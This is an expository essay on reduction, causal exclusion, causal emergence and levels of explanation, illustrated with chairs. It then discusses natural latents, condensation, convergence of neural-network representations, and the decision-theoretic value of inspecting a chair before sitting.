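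Jerry Fodor argued in 1974 that most sciences have no laws linking their terms to those of physics. Gresham's law in economics holds that bad money drives out good, because people spend debased coins and hoard sound ones. To derive it from physics, we would need a physical description of money. But money can be a string of shells, a printed note or a signed cheque, which have nothing physical in common that matters to the law, and people keep inventing new kinds. The description would be an endless list joined by "or", and Fodor denied that such a list could feature in a law. Chairs raise the same difficulty, since people make them from steel, oak, wicker and even ice. Philosophers use the term "multiple realisability" for the way things of one kind can take many physical forms.

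One of the reductionists' two answers is Jaegwon Kim's proposal to reduce one kind of case at a time. Engineers do this when they derive the strength of steel chairs from the properties of steel and the strength of oak chairs from the properties of oak. This works, but it gives up a single explanation of what all chairs do.

A better answer is to look for something that the cases share at the lower level. Temperature turns out to be multiply realisable too, because the inside of a hot oven has a temperature even if it contains only radiation and no molecules. Physicists nevertheless have one definition for gases, radiation and magnets:

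1/T = change in entropy ÷ change in energy,

with volume and the like held fixed. Entropy here is k times the logarithm of the number of low-level states that fit what we know about the system as a whole. The definition mentions no particular material, but all its ingredients come from the lower level.

Chairs can also be described in terms of forces and positions. Whatever its material, a chair has a surface at about knee height that stays nearly still under a load of 800 newtons, and we could add a few more physical conditions to exclude low walls and tree stumps. Money is harder to describe this way. It is whatever people will accept in payment, so a physical description of it would have to include their brains. Multiple realisability is therefore a fairly small obstacle to reducing chairs to physics, but a serious one to reducing economics.

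List argues more generally that a high-level sentence would rarely have a low-level translation. Suppose the high-level facts supervene on the low-level ones, meaning that they cannot differ unless the low-level facts differ too. Each high-level sentence, such as "the chair is upright", is then true in some set of low-level worlds, and its translation must be a low-level sentence that is true in exactly those worlds. But if there are infinitely many low-level worlds, there are uncountably many sets of them, while a language has only as many sentences as there are whole numbers. Almost all the sets therefore have no sentence to describe them.

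The argument shows that supervenience doesn't guarantee reduction. It is much weaker as evidence that any actual reduction will fail, because the host's language also has only countably many sentences, and the sets she talks about are far from a random sample. Neil Dewar, Samuel Fletcher and Laurenz Hudetz have found conditions under which supervenience does guarantee reduction. The main condition is that a single description can cover both levels and the map between them. List replies that this comes close to assuming the bridge laws.

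### What is left for the chair to do?

Kim also developed the best-known argument against high-level causes. He was concerned with minds, and set out the argument at length in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998), but we can state it for a chair:

1. The chair's being intact causes the sitter to stay up.
2. Whether the chair is intact depends entirely on its atoms.
3. Being intact is not the same property as any arrangement of atoms.
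4. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Here, the arrangement of the atoms is sufficient.
5. No event has two separate sufficient causes at the same time, except in cases of overdetermination, as when two gunmen fire fatal shots at once.
6. The chair and its atoms are not like two gunmen.

If premises 2 to 6 are true, the atoms do all the causing and premise 1 is false. Philosophers call this the causal exclusion argument, and Merricks used a version of it to argue that the baseball does not exist.

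Almost everyone agrees that the chair depends on its atoms, since nobody could break it without moving some of them. A reductionist will reject premise 3 and hold that the chair's being intact this evening is the same thing as its atoms holding together, so there is one cause with two names. The forces on a sitter support this view. An 80 kg sitter needs an upward push of about 785 newtons, and the atoms at the surface of the seat supply it. If the chair supplied another 785 newtons of its own, the sitter would accelerate upwards.

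Kim himself thought that properties we can reduce in this way escape the argument. He pointed out that a ten-kilogram table can do things that none of its particles can. He worried mainly about conscious experience, which he doubted anyone could reduce.

Premise 4 is easier to misread than to reject. The exact arrangement of the atoms may be sufficient for the sitter to stay up, given the floor and the sitter, but it includes a great deal of detail that makes no difference to that outcome. *Causal Emergence 2.0* gives the example of a thermostat that reads 20°C. The position and speed of every particle in the room would be enough to predict the reading, but the reading requires only that the room be at that temperature, and countless other arrangements would have produced it too.

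In 1992, Stephen Yablo used this idea to reply to premise 5. A pigeon trained to peck at red things sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. The triangle's being scarlet was sufficient, but the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson, so Yablo holds that the triangle's being red is the better candidate for the cause. He calls such a cause proportional to its effect, because it includes enough to bring about the effect and little more. Red and scarlet don't compete as causes, since being scarlet is one way of being red. Likewise, this arrangement of atoms is one way for the chair to be intact.

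The interventionist reply, which owes most to James Woodward, defends premise 1. Sawing through a leg makes the sitter fall, but replacing a few million atoms with others while the chair remains intact does not. Intervening on whether the chair is intact therefore changes what happens to the sitter. Michael Baumgartner objected that a proper test should hold the other causes fixed, and nobody can change whether the chair is intact while holding its atoms fixed. Woodward answered that this demand makes no sense for variables that depend on each other by necessity. For example, a doctor can't change 2 × LDL − HDL while keeping both LDL and HDL the same.

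The interventionist reply does not work for every high-level variable. Setting total cholesterol, for example, has no definite effect on heart risk. List and Peter Menzies argued in 2009 that a high-level cause can even exclude a lower-level one. If a cause is whatever makes the difference, the exact arrangement of the atoms is sometimes not the cause, because a slightly different arrangement would have had the same result.

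As for premise 6, Karen Bennett has pointed out that the gunmen are a poor comparison. Two fatal shots at the same moment would be a coincidence because either gunman could have fired without the other. There is no such coincidence with the chair, since its atoms could not have held together in this way unless the chair was intact.

The atoms do all the pushing, and adding the chair's push to theirs counts the same push twice. Someone who thinks of causing as pushing may therefore feel that these replies change the subject. But a person who wants to know what to check before sitting down needs the cause that makes the difference, which is whether the chair is intact.

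### Can the high level carry more information?

According to *Emergence as the conversion of information*, the reductionist's "null hypothesis" is that high-level descriptions are useful only because our computing power is limited. In *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel tries to refute this using a measure called effective information. An experimenter sets a system to each of its states equally often and observes the state that follows. Effective information is the number of bits she learns about the resulting state from knowing which state she set.

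One of his examples has four states. Each of the first three leads to any of those three with probability 1/3, and the fourth always leads to itself. We can picture a chair that guests leave by the window, the table or the door, at random, every day, until it breaks and stays in the shed for good. (In this simple model it never breaks by itself, and only an intervention can put it in the shed or bring it back.)

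If the experimenter chooses each of the four states equally often, all four results are equally likely, which makes 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing her choice removes all of it when she chooses the shed. Otherwise log₂3, or 1.58 bits, remains. The effective information is therefore

2 − (3/4 × 1.58) = 0.81 bits.

If she groups the first three states as "intact" and calls the fourth "broken", each group always leads to itself. If she chooses each group equally often, the result has 1 bit of uncertainty, and knowing her choice removes all of it. Hoel calls this increase, from 0.81 bits at the low level to 1 bit at the high level, causal emergence. Grouping doesn't always raise the figure. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* describes a network with 1.15 bits at the low level, where one way of grouping raises the figure to 1.55 and another lowers it to 0.18.

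The main objection is that the experimenter has changed her interventions. She broke the chair in a quarter of the low-level trials but in half of the high-level ones. If she uses the same interventions at both levels, the difference disappears.

| How often she breaks the chair | Low-level information | High-level information |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the time | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |

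The high level can never win such a matched comparison, because summarising causes and effects cannot add information about how they are related.

Hoel admits that choosing a high-level model "warps" the interventions, and defends this by comparing such models to codes. Claude Shannon showed that a noisy channel has a maximum rate of reliable communication, which a sender reaches only by choosing the right mix of signals. A sender using the four-state system as a channel can transmit a 12-bit message in six steps with many errors, or in twelve steps with none by using only "intact" and "broken". Hoel adds that nature may sometimes intervene on a system in the proportions that suit a high-level model. These are good reasons for a sender to think in terms of two states, but someone with the four-state description could choose the same mix and get the same 1 bit.

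There is also a case for giving the states at each level equal weight. *Flickering Emergences* explains that a flat distribution imitates a controlled experiment, because it removes any bias from how often the system happens to visit each state. *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026) adds that if experimenters had to use the same weights at every level, they would have to weight the positions of a light switch by the atoms in them, which no scientist does.

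Hoel revised that paper's theory in 2025 in response to criticism of the flat distribution. The revision starts from two simpler ideas, sufficiency and necessity. A cause is sufficient to the extent that the effect follows when the cause occurs, and necessary to the extent that the effect does not follow without it. A level adds causal power if it increases the two together. *Consilience in Causation* reports that more than a dozen measures of causation, many from different fields, can be greater at a high level. Under the revised theory, a high level can add causal power even when the interventions match across levels.

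In the four-state system, such a gain can come from dividing the same amount of information by a smaller maximum. One version of the new score is the information a level carries divided by the most it could carry with that many states, which is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two. If the experimenter breaks the chair half the time, both levels carry 1 bit, but the low level scores 0.5 and the high level scores 1. Hoel's own demonstration of the improvement works similarly. It uses a system with two blocks of four states, where each state leads at random to any state in its own block. Both levels carry 1 bit, so the old measure shows no emergence, but the new score rises from 1/3 to 1.

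The other version, which uses sufficiency and necessity directly, favours the high level partly because high-level effects are less specific. For example, an intact chair is certain to be intact tomorrow, but there is only a one-in-three chance that it will be by the window.

The new score measures how tightly causes and effects fit together at a given level, which helps someone decide which variables to act on. It doesn't show that the chair does anything its atoms don't, and it doesn't refute the null hypothesis as a claim about information. Hoel no longer claims that high levels override low-level causes, as his earlier theory sometimes implied, but he still holds that they add causal power.

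The revision also divides the credit among several levels instead of giving it all to one. Hoel starts from the full list of states, merges them step by step, and records the gain at each step. He then calculates how evenly the gains are distributed. The result was 1.67 bits for a system where the last step contributed most, and 2.56 bits for a similar system with more structure at the intermediate levels. The method assumes one chosen order of merging. Searching for the best grouping soon becomes impractical, because the number of possible groupings rises from 4,140 for eight states to more than 50 trillion for twenty.

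### Do explanations come in levels at all?

In her chapter of Robertson and Wilson's collection, Angela Potochnik rejects the assumption, shared by everyone else in these disputes, that different explanations of the same thing are finer and coarser accounts of it. She agrees with Fodor that the special sciences don't reduce to physics, but she finds his examples suspicious because nobody does research on the physics of shell-money exchanges. Nor does anyone research the exact atomic structure of one square peg that won't go through a round hole, which was Putnam's example.

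She argues that when scientists do offer several explanations of one thing, the explanations usually concern different causes. Neuroscientists explain a tendency to aggression by structures in the brain, geneticists by genes, and sociologists by people's surroundings. None of these causes is made up of the others. They are separate influences, and some affect the others.

Suppose a hired chair collapses at a wedding. An engineer blames a cracked weld, the caterer blames the damp shed where the firm keeps its chairs, and an inspector blames a safety rule that doesn't require regular checks. The shed and the rule are not coarser descriptions of the weld. Someone who described the chair only as furniture, materials or atoms would never find out about the rule. Potochnik calls the assumption that explanations lie in or near the thing being explained "localism", and she thinks both reductionists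 and their opponents have made it.

She also objects to the idea that higher-level explanations are more general. An explanation's generality depends on which details its author leaves out, and two authors may leave out different ones. Some explanations in microphysics apply almost everywhere, while many in biology apply to very few cases.

Potochnik's criticism is convincing against a single ladder of sciences or explanations. It is weaker against levels of description defined as coarse-graining maps, which connect descriptions of the same system and need not form a ladder. A bounded reasoner still has to decide how finely to describe the weld. Potochnik's point is that the reasoner must also decide whether to look at the weld or the shed, and no map between levels can settle that choice.

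Potochnik's chapter also discusses William Wimsatt, who in the 1970s proposed a looser idea of levels as "local maxima of regularity and predictability". He conjectured that a graph of how predictable things are against their size would have peaks, with a high, sharp one at single atoms and lower, broader ones at larger sizes. The conjecture remains untested, and the louse on the whale is a counterexample to any strict version of it.

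The steel in the chair fits the conjecture, at least for stiffness. The bonds between iron atoms are much alike, and so are one-millimetre cubes of the steel, but pieces a few grains across differ from one another. A description of the steel in terms of those pieces would need many numbers and still predict poorly. If much of the world is like this, the patterns that are reliable and take few numbers to describe occur at certain sizes for any reasoner, which would give different reasoners a reason to arrive at similar concepts.

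## Would different reasoners arrive at the same high-level concepts?

If reliable patterns occur at certain sizes, a visitor who had never met a human might also treat a chair as one thing. But no reasoner has to do this to predict well. Two models can make exactly the same predictions but use quite different objects to explain them, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous.

Suppose a factory paints each steel chair a single colour, chosen from eight. Alice and Bob study pairs of photographs, one of a chair's left front leg and one of its right, taken close enough to show every scratch. Alice explains why the legs match by supposing that each chair has a colour. Bob supposes that each chair has a "template", which holds the complete appearance of the left leg, including its scratches. In his model, the right leg takes its colour from the template and gets its scratches by chance.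 Alice and Bob will always agree about what a photograph is likely to show.

Alice's colour and Bob's template are both latent variables, which are quantities in a model that explain observations but aren't directly observed themselves. Bob can work out Alice's variable from his own because his template includes a colour, but Alice can't work out Bob's from hers. Whether different reasoners share concepts depends largely on when one can work out the other's variables from their own.

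### What still matters far away

In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* (2020), Wentworth proposed that a useful summary of something keeps the information that matters to things far away from it and drops the rest. His main example is a computer that adds 4 and 3. The exact voltages in the part of the chip that does the addition make no difference to anything more than a few micrometres away, except through the numbers that pass in and out. So people can ignore the voltages and work with the numbers when they predict what will appear on the screen.

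An astronomer does the same when she works out how other stars pull on the sun. She needs each star's total mass and the position of its centre of mass, but not how the mass is distributed inside it. For a star like the sun at the distance of Alpha Centauri, that distribution would change the pull by less than about one part in 10¹⁵.

To state this exactly, let x be the detailed state of one region and f(x) a summary of it. The summary is good enough for prediction if

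P(far-away things | x) = P(far-away things | f(x)).

Anyone using a summary f(x) of the nearby details x averages over the details it leaves out. For planning, Wentworth also requires that any two ways of setting x that give the same f(x) have the same effects far away, even if somebody also intervenes on the far-away things. A driver going from San Francisco to Los Angeles can plan her route through Los Angeles separately if all that matters from San Francisco is which highway she leaves on and when.

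Such summaries can leave out details that matter. One reader of the essay mentioned row hammer, an attack in which a program reads one row of a memory chip so often that stored bits change in the row beside it. The electric charges that programmers normally ignore then affect the whole computation. The proposal also depends on what counts as nearby. Scratches on a chair leg matter to someone who runs a hand along it, but not to someone across the room.

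### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, replace the idea of distance with two or more separate observations, such as the photographs of the two legs. They call a latent variable Λ natural if it meets two conditions. For observations X₁ and X₂, these are:

- mediation: once we know Λ, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂, so P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) × P(x₂ | λ);
- redundancy: we can read Λ off either observation alone, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

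The photographs show how the two conditions work together.

| Latent variable | Makes the legs independent? | Readable from either leg? |
|---|---|---|
| The chair's colour | Yes | Yes |
| Bob's template | Yes | No |
| The colour and all the scratches on both legs | Yes | No |
| Whether the colour is red | No | Yes |

The template fails redundancy because a photograph of the right leg doesn't show the left leg's scratches. "Whether it is red" fails mediation because two legs that aren't red still have to match in color, so if one is blue, the other must be too.

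Their first theorem is that any variable that satisfies mediation determines any variable that satisfies redundancy. If it didn't, there would be some chair for which we knew the mediating variable and still gave equal odds to two values of the redundant one, say red and blue. Mediation makes the legs independent once we know the mediating variable, so half of such chairs would have one red leg and one blue leg. But redundancy requires the legs to match every time, so the mediating variable must leave only one possible value for the redundant one.

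A natural latent is a variable that fully explains the connection between two observations and that we can work out from either one alone. Anyone who has a variable that fully explains the connection can therefore work out the natural latent from it. The natural latent contains the least information of any variable that explains the connection, and the most of any that we can work out from either observation alone. If two people each have a natural latent for the same observations, each can compute the other's.

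The second theorem is that no other kind of variable has this guarantee. Suppose Alice wants to be sure that Bob can compute her variable, knowing only that he makes the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and that his latent variable explains the connection between them. Bob might use X₁ as his latent variable, as he does with the template, because once X₁ is known, it gives no further information about X₂. Alice's variable must therefore be computable from X₁. Bob might instead use X₂, so her variable must be computable from X₂ too. This is the redundancy condition. Her variable already meets the mediation condition because it explains the connection between X₁ and X₂.

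Temperature is an example of a high-level concept that different reasoners might arrive at. When a gas has settled down in a closed box, any small piece of it is enough to measure the temperature. A cubic millimetre of air holds about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules, and their average kinetic energy gives the temperature to within about two millionths of a degree. The molecules' collisions quickly scramble everything else, so once we know the temperature, the details of one piece are almost no help in predicting those of another piece some distance away.

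Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a reason to expect even a vastly better reasoner to use the same quantity. Someone who could measure and compute without limit could predict the exact velocity of a particular molecule a long time from now. Anyone else, however intelligent, could do no better than a competent physicist, who would predict a standard spread of velocities that depends on the average energy.

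### How close is close enough?

Real cases satisfy the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits of leftover uncertainty. In one of their examples, Carol picks a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then flips it another 1,000 times and notes the median again.

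The coin's bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the flips are independent once we know the bias. The median of the first batch nearly satisfies redundancy. Someone who sees only the second batch is left with 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that median on average, compared with 1 bit for a 50/50 guess. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which make up about 6% of the possibilities. By the approximate version of the first theorem, the bias determines the median to within the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, or 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits. A more careful proof lowers this bound to 0.058 bits.

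The median is not a natural latent, since a batch with 900 heads and one with 510 have the same median but lead us to expect different things from the next batch. Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias to be an approximate natural latent. However, no number of flips determines the bias exactly, so we would have to round it. If we round it to the nearest tenth, either batch will usually determine the rounded value. But a coin rounded to 0.6 could have a bias of 0.56 or 0.64, so the two batches remain correlated even when we know the rounded value. Finer rounding reduces this correlation, but each batch then determines the value less often. Temperature has the same problem in principle, although the differences involved are millionths of a degree.

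Often no natural latent exists. An exact one must be a quantity that can be determined from either observation alone and that accounts for everything else the two have in common. Earlier we imagined a chair that guests leave at random by the window, the table or the door, unless it is broken and in the shed for good. Whether that chair is intact is an exact natural latent between its state today and its state tomorrow. We can tell from either day's state whether it is intact, and once we know that, knowing where it stood today doesn't help us predict where it will stand tomorrow.

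The chair that can be sound, cracked or collapsed has no exact natural latent between this month's state and next month's. A chair that is cracked next month may have been sound or cracked this month, and one that has collapsed by then may have been cracked or collapsed. So no way of dividing the three states into groups guarantees that the chair will be in the same group both months, even though each month's state is strong evidence about the other's. Only an approximate latent exists, and it works because most chairs don't change state in a given month.

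### Storing knowledge so that it is easy to look up

A natural latent, where one exists, is a single undivided variable, but people who know about chairs have many concepts that fit together. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) deals with systems of latent variables. Abram Demski explains the theory in *Condensation* by contrasting it with compression. A compressed file takes up as little room as possible, but a reader usually has to unpack the whole file to find out anything. Eisenstat asks how to store information so that answering each question requires reading as little of it as possible.

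Demski imagines an information desk with a shelf of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions, and the clerk fetches every notebook that has any of those tags. The aim is to minimize the amount of text fetched. If questions about flowing water and questions about animal populations both need differential equations, it is best to put differential equations in a separate notebook that carries both sets of tags. If the material were copied into both of the other notebooks instead, the clerk would fetch it twice whenever somebody asked about both subjects.

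In the mathematical version, the answers are random variables and the notebooks are latent variables. The score for a set of questions is the total uncertainty, in bits, of all the latent variables tagged with any of them. Each variable's uncertainty is measured given the more widely tagged ones that the clerk fetches with it. The score can never be less than the uncertainty in the answers to those questions. A condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every set of questions.

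Suppose the answers are the positions of 36 points on a sheet of paper. The points form four clusters of the same shape, which may be round or stretched along either diagonal. The clusters lie close together in two groups. One way to store the points is in sequence, recording each as a correction to a prediction made from all the earlier ones. Another is to encode the whole sheet as one block of numbers. A third is to store the common shape, the two group centres, the four cluster centres, and each point's offset from its cluster's centre, which makes 1 + 2 + 4 + 36 = 43 pieces.

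| Question | In sequence | One block | By groups and clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the first point? | 1 piece | Everything | 4 pieces |
| Where is the last point? | 36 pieces | Everything | 4 pieces |
| Where are all the points? | 36 pieces | Everything | 43 pieces |

The sequence and the block use the least possible text when a question covers all the points, but much more than necessary for most smaller sets of questions. The clustered scheme is close to the minimum for most sets. It uses slightly more because the clerk fetches the exact centres and shape, which can't be worked out exactly from the few points in question. The excess is small when a single point gives a good idea of where its cluster lies. So condensation works best when one example is enough to learn the concept, which is much the same as the redundancy condition.

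Eisenstat has proved that two perfect condensations of the same questions must correspond. If two people each have one, either person can take any concept, together with all the more general ones above it, and compute the other's version of that whole group.

The two theories are closely related. From a natural latent we can build a simple condensation, with one notebook tagged with every question and one more for each question alone, and the error at most doubles. In the other direction, if we take a good condensation, pick any set of questions and collect all the notebooks that bear on more than one of them, we get a weaker kind of natural latent. We can work it out from all the observations but one, but not always from a single observation. For example, a single point from one of the four clusters is enough to estimate that cluster's centre, but not the neighbouring cluster's. We get an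 ordinary natural latent only when no smaller set of questions has anything further in common.

Condensation also has limitations. Demski notes that a perfect or even nearly perfect condensation isn't always possible, that the theory ignores how much computation is required, and that the rule about fetching every tagged notebook is hard to justify except by the results it leads to.

Two people's concepts can also agree without matching one to one. According to *Research directions in condensation*, a 2026 survey of open problems, two nearly perfect condensations should match one to one if their concepts are well separated. Otherwise, it may take a few of one person's variables to determine one of the other's. The survey's example is a path that goes up or down by one step at random. Two people could summarise the path by recording its height at a few chosen times, then at times in between,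 and so on. If they choose different times, no single number in one record matches a number in the other, but a few neighbouring numbers usually give a good estimate of it. Trees and their branches pose a similar problem, because a large branch is both a detail of the tree and part of the evidence for the tree's overall shape.

### What the theorems take for granted

Alice and Bob have to agree about the probabilities of the two observations, though not about anything else in the world. They also have to divide what they see in the same way. In *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's programme, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) show why this matters with the example of two particles that are either both on the left or both on the right. If we describe the particles by their positions, we can work out the side from either position, so both observations contain that information. But we could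 equally well describe them by their midpoint and the distance between them. We can then work out the side only from the midpoint, so the two numbers have no information in common.

Wentworth replied that there is a preferred way to divide up the world, because things mostly affect what is next to them. He expects reasoners to start from local patches of space, since their senses don't deliver mixtures of distant ones. How they describe each patch makes no difference. One reviewer was not convinced, because physicists reasonably describe large numbers of particles by a centre of mass and distances from it. The host does much the same when she thinks of her chair's position and orientation. Wentworth's reply works better for the raw observations a reasoner starts from than for the variables it uses later.

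Chan and colleagues also object that theorems about information ignore how much computation translation takes. Some codes are easy to apply but practically impossible to undo. A message encoded this way contains all the information in the original, so it determines the original in the theorems' sense, but no bounded reasoner could recover the original from it. Bob's latent variable could likewise determine Alice's without any bounded reasoner being able to work out hers from his. Wentworth agreed and said he was working on the problem, but the 2025 theorems still account only for information.

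Soares objected that at least one of the earlier theorems held only for infinitely many variables, and asked how it applied to windows, of which there are finitely many. Chan and colleagues made a similar point about distance. How fast a gear is turning matters to someone standing next to it but not to someone in another galaxy, so a theorem about what remains relevant at infinite distance would discard most of the concepts people use. Wentworth accepted this and said that the finite case was harder than he had expected. The 2025 theorems largely answer this objection, since they require only two observations and give explicit error bounds.

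The 2025 theorems show what follows if a natural latent exists, but not how common natural latents are. They therefore leave open Soares's other question, why compact summaries exist so often. He argued that one of Wentworth's earlier results, about how simple such summaries are, came close to assuming its own conclusion, and Wentworth conceded that this was a large gap.

Different reasoners would arrive at the same concept of a chair partly because people build so many chairs. If a factory has made a thousand chairs to one design, anyone can work out the design from a single chair and use it to predict the others. If the factory had made only one, its exact dimensions would not help predict other chairs. A concept can therefore become natural because enough people act on it. Similarly, the genes shared by all trees of a species can be learned from one tree and used to predict the others.

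### Does it depend on what the reasoner wants?

The host and the scrap dealer keep different facts about a chair. This is compatible with a modest form of the hypothesis, in which most reasoners draw on the same stock of concepts but differ in which ones they learn. Chan and colleagues give the example of a turning gear. One reasoner might track its speed, another its mass and a third its temperature, but none would track the exact motion of one atom inside it.

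The hypothesis also requires the stock of concepts to consist of separate items. Otherwise one person could track three parts speed to one part temperature, another could track two parts to one, and there would be a continuous range of slightly different concepts. Chan and colleagues found no theorem that excluded this. Condensation makes some progress because it divides knowledge into pieces, but the pieces depend partly on which questions a person chooses. Demski reports that Eisenstat thinks reasoners can share concepts without there being one correct way to represent the world. Demski adds that the mathematics doesn't reflect this view, because once the questions are fixed, it gives conditions under which one set of latent variables is correct.

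A reasoner's goals affect which observations it tries to connect, and the theorems apply only after that choice. Soares guesses that if we relax the definition to cover things like windows, there will be a great many natural concepts, and the ones a mind attends to will depend on its design, training and aims. This matters to anyone who hopes to define a machine's goal by pointing at a latent variable inside it.

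No theorem shows that learning leads to natural latents either, but Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect it. Systems that have to pass their predictions through a narrow channel will tend to keep the least information they need to predict well, and systems that must not depend on any single input will tend to rely on what many inputs have in common. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which they could hardly do unless they had already picked out most of the likely meanings.

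### Do trained networks agree?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that the internal representations of neural networks become more alike as the networks grow more capable, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. Under their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, this happens because all the networks are approaching the same statistical model of reality. A network represents each input as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which we can treat as a point in space. To compare an image network with a language network, researchers give one photographs and the other the matching captions, then check whether the two sets of points are arranged similarly.

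*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that many of the usual similarity scores rise with the size of the networks, even if the networks have nothing in common. One cause is width, the number of values in each embedding. For purely random embeddings spread equally in every direction, centred kernel alignment, a popular score, is about d/(n + d), where d is the width and n is the number of photographs. The score that counts shared neighbours is much less affected. It finds the k nearest neighbours of each photograph in one network and of its caption in the other, and measures what fraction are the same. By chance this fraction is k/(n − 1). With 1,000 photographs and ten neighbours, unrelated networks would score as follows:

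| Width of both networks | Centred kernel alignment | Shared neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,000 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

The other cause is network depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons, while two 48-layer networks give 2,304. If the scores were independent random noise, the best of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of 2,304 about 3.5.

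Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer match the photographs. They repeat the comparison many times with shuffled captions, including the search for the best layer, and count only similarity above what shuffled data normally produce. After this correction, the trend towards similar overall arrangements largely disappeared. Networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text still placed many of the same items close together, but the distances between those items did not match. The researchers propose that networks converge only on which items are neighbours, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

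A later paper, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), disputes that networks agree only on which items are neighbours. Like the earlier paper, it corrects for chance, but it also finds agreement in how items are related across the whole collection, and this agreement generally increases with the capacity of the models. The agreement becomes much weaker as the test requires a closer match of actual distances, which is consistent with the earlier paper. The networks' representations seem to share relations between items more than exact distances, and how far the shared relations extend depends on the test.

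A more practical test is to translate one network's embeddings into another's. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for text models that differed in design, size and training data, without using any matched pairs of examples. The translated embeddings pointed in nearly the same directions as the second model's own embeddings of the same text, and they kept enough information to infer sensitive facts about the original documents. Such translation would be very hard if the models had organised language in unrelated ways.

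Translation between image models works less well. *Nature vs. Nurture*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, describes an attempt to link many image models through one shared space. The translations had clear limits, and their successes and failures formed something like a family tree that followed the models' design and how they had learned. However, the study used linear translators, which can miss information that a network stores in another form, as we saw with causal abstraction. Older results are also mixed. Chan and colleagues cite work in which image networks learned similar features and classified examples in a similar order, but they also cite a study in which small networks with the same design and data learned different representations of the same mathematical task.

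None of these tests checks whether the variables that networks share satisfy mediation and redundancy, so the tests support the general hypothesis more than the theory of natural latents. The models have also learned largely from photographs and sentences produced by people. Someone photographing a chair usually stands a couple of metres away and fits all of it into the picture, and someone writing a caption calls it a chair. Networks trained on such material could share a concept of a chair because the photographers and writers did. A fairer test would use systems trained on quite different measurements, such as the vibrations of a floor or the forces on a robot's hand, and check whether they too had a variable for whether the chair is intact.

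## When should a reasoner change level, and which should it believe when two disagree?

Someone who has the concept of an intact chair must still decide when to rely on it. The host usually glances at a chair, sees that it looks intact and sits down. She could also turn it over and examine the joints, or pay an engineer to calculate the stress in every weld. According to decision theory, she should look closer when the expected improvement in her decision is worth more than the time, effort and money needed to look.

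### What a closer look is worth

Suppose sitting down safely is worth 1 to the host, a collapse is worth −100, and staying on her feet is worth 0. Inspecting the joints costs 0.1 and always reveals whether the chair will hold. If p is the probability of a collapse, her options have these expected values:

- sit without looking: (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−100) = 1 − 101p;
- stay standing: 0;
- inspect, and sit only if the joints are sound: (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 − 0.1 = 0.9 − p.

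Inspecting is better than sitting straight down if 100p is more than 0.1, which means p is above 0.001. It is better than standing if p is below 0.9. So inspecting is her best option when the chair's risk of failing is between 0.001 and 0.9.

A creak can raise p, the probability that a chair is about to collapse, enough that the host should inspect the chair before sitting. Suppose one chair in 10,000 is about to collapse, half of those creak first, and 1% of sound chairs creak. Before the host hears anything, p is 0.0001 and she should just sit. By Bayes' rule, a creak raises p to about 0.005. Sitting without inspecting is now worth about 0.5 and inspecting about 0.9, so she should inspect.

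Real inspections miss some faults. If hers misses half of all faulty joints, it prevents half as many collapses, so p must exceed 0.002 for the inspection to be worthwhile. Extra detail also doesn't help if it could not change what she does. For example, measuring the temperature of the steel to a thousandth of a degree would not affect her decision to sit down.

Detail about one sitting is worth at most 0.99 to her, a value it reaches when p is about 0.01 and sitting and standing are equally good. If an engineer's calculation costs 50, she should never buy one for a single dinner. A hire firm with 1,000 chairs of the same design might buy it, since one calculation informs a thousand decisions. Two people with the same chair and the same evidence can therefore be right to use different levels. Engineers make a similar trade when they put a fine mesh around one weld and treat the rest of the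 frame as beams.

### The cost of deciding whether to look

The host needs a value for p to use the rule, and estimating p takes thought. She could ask whether a better estimate would be worth the effort, but answering that also takes effort, and so on without end.

To know exactly how good a simplified model is, a reasoner has to compare its results with those of the full model, but once she has run the full model, she no longer needs the simplified one. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, citing Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's work of 1991.

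In a discussion of MIRI's text on embedded agents, one reader pointed out that "search all the practical strategies and follow the best" is not itself a practical strategy, and concluded that such an ideal cannot explain why any real reasoner does well. Another reader brought up chess, where nobody can search every possible game to its end, but a program can play well by searching a few moves ahead and then estimating who is winning. The first reader replied that there are many ways to approximate the same ideal, and some work badly, so the ideal does not explain why the good ones work.

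The host can avoid the regress by adopting a habit that doesn't require estimating p for each new chair. With the figures above, three habits compare as follows.

| Habit | Average cost per sitting | Average benefit per sitting | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never inspect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always inspect | 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.09 |
| Inspect if the chair creaks | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.004 |

She might learn the third habit from experience, or from her mother, without knowing any of these numbers. It works as long as dangerous chairs creak, but it fails if a plastic chair splits without a sound. Chen and colleagues similarly object to theories in which people learn from past cases how useful each simplification is, because such lessons do not carry over easily to new tasks.

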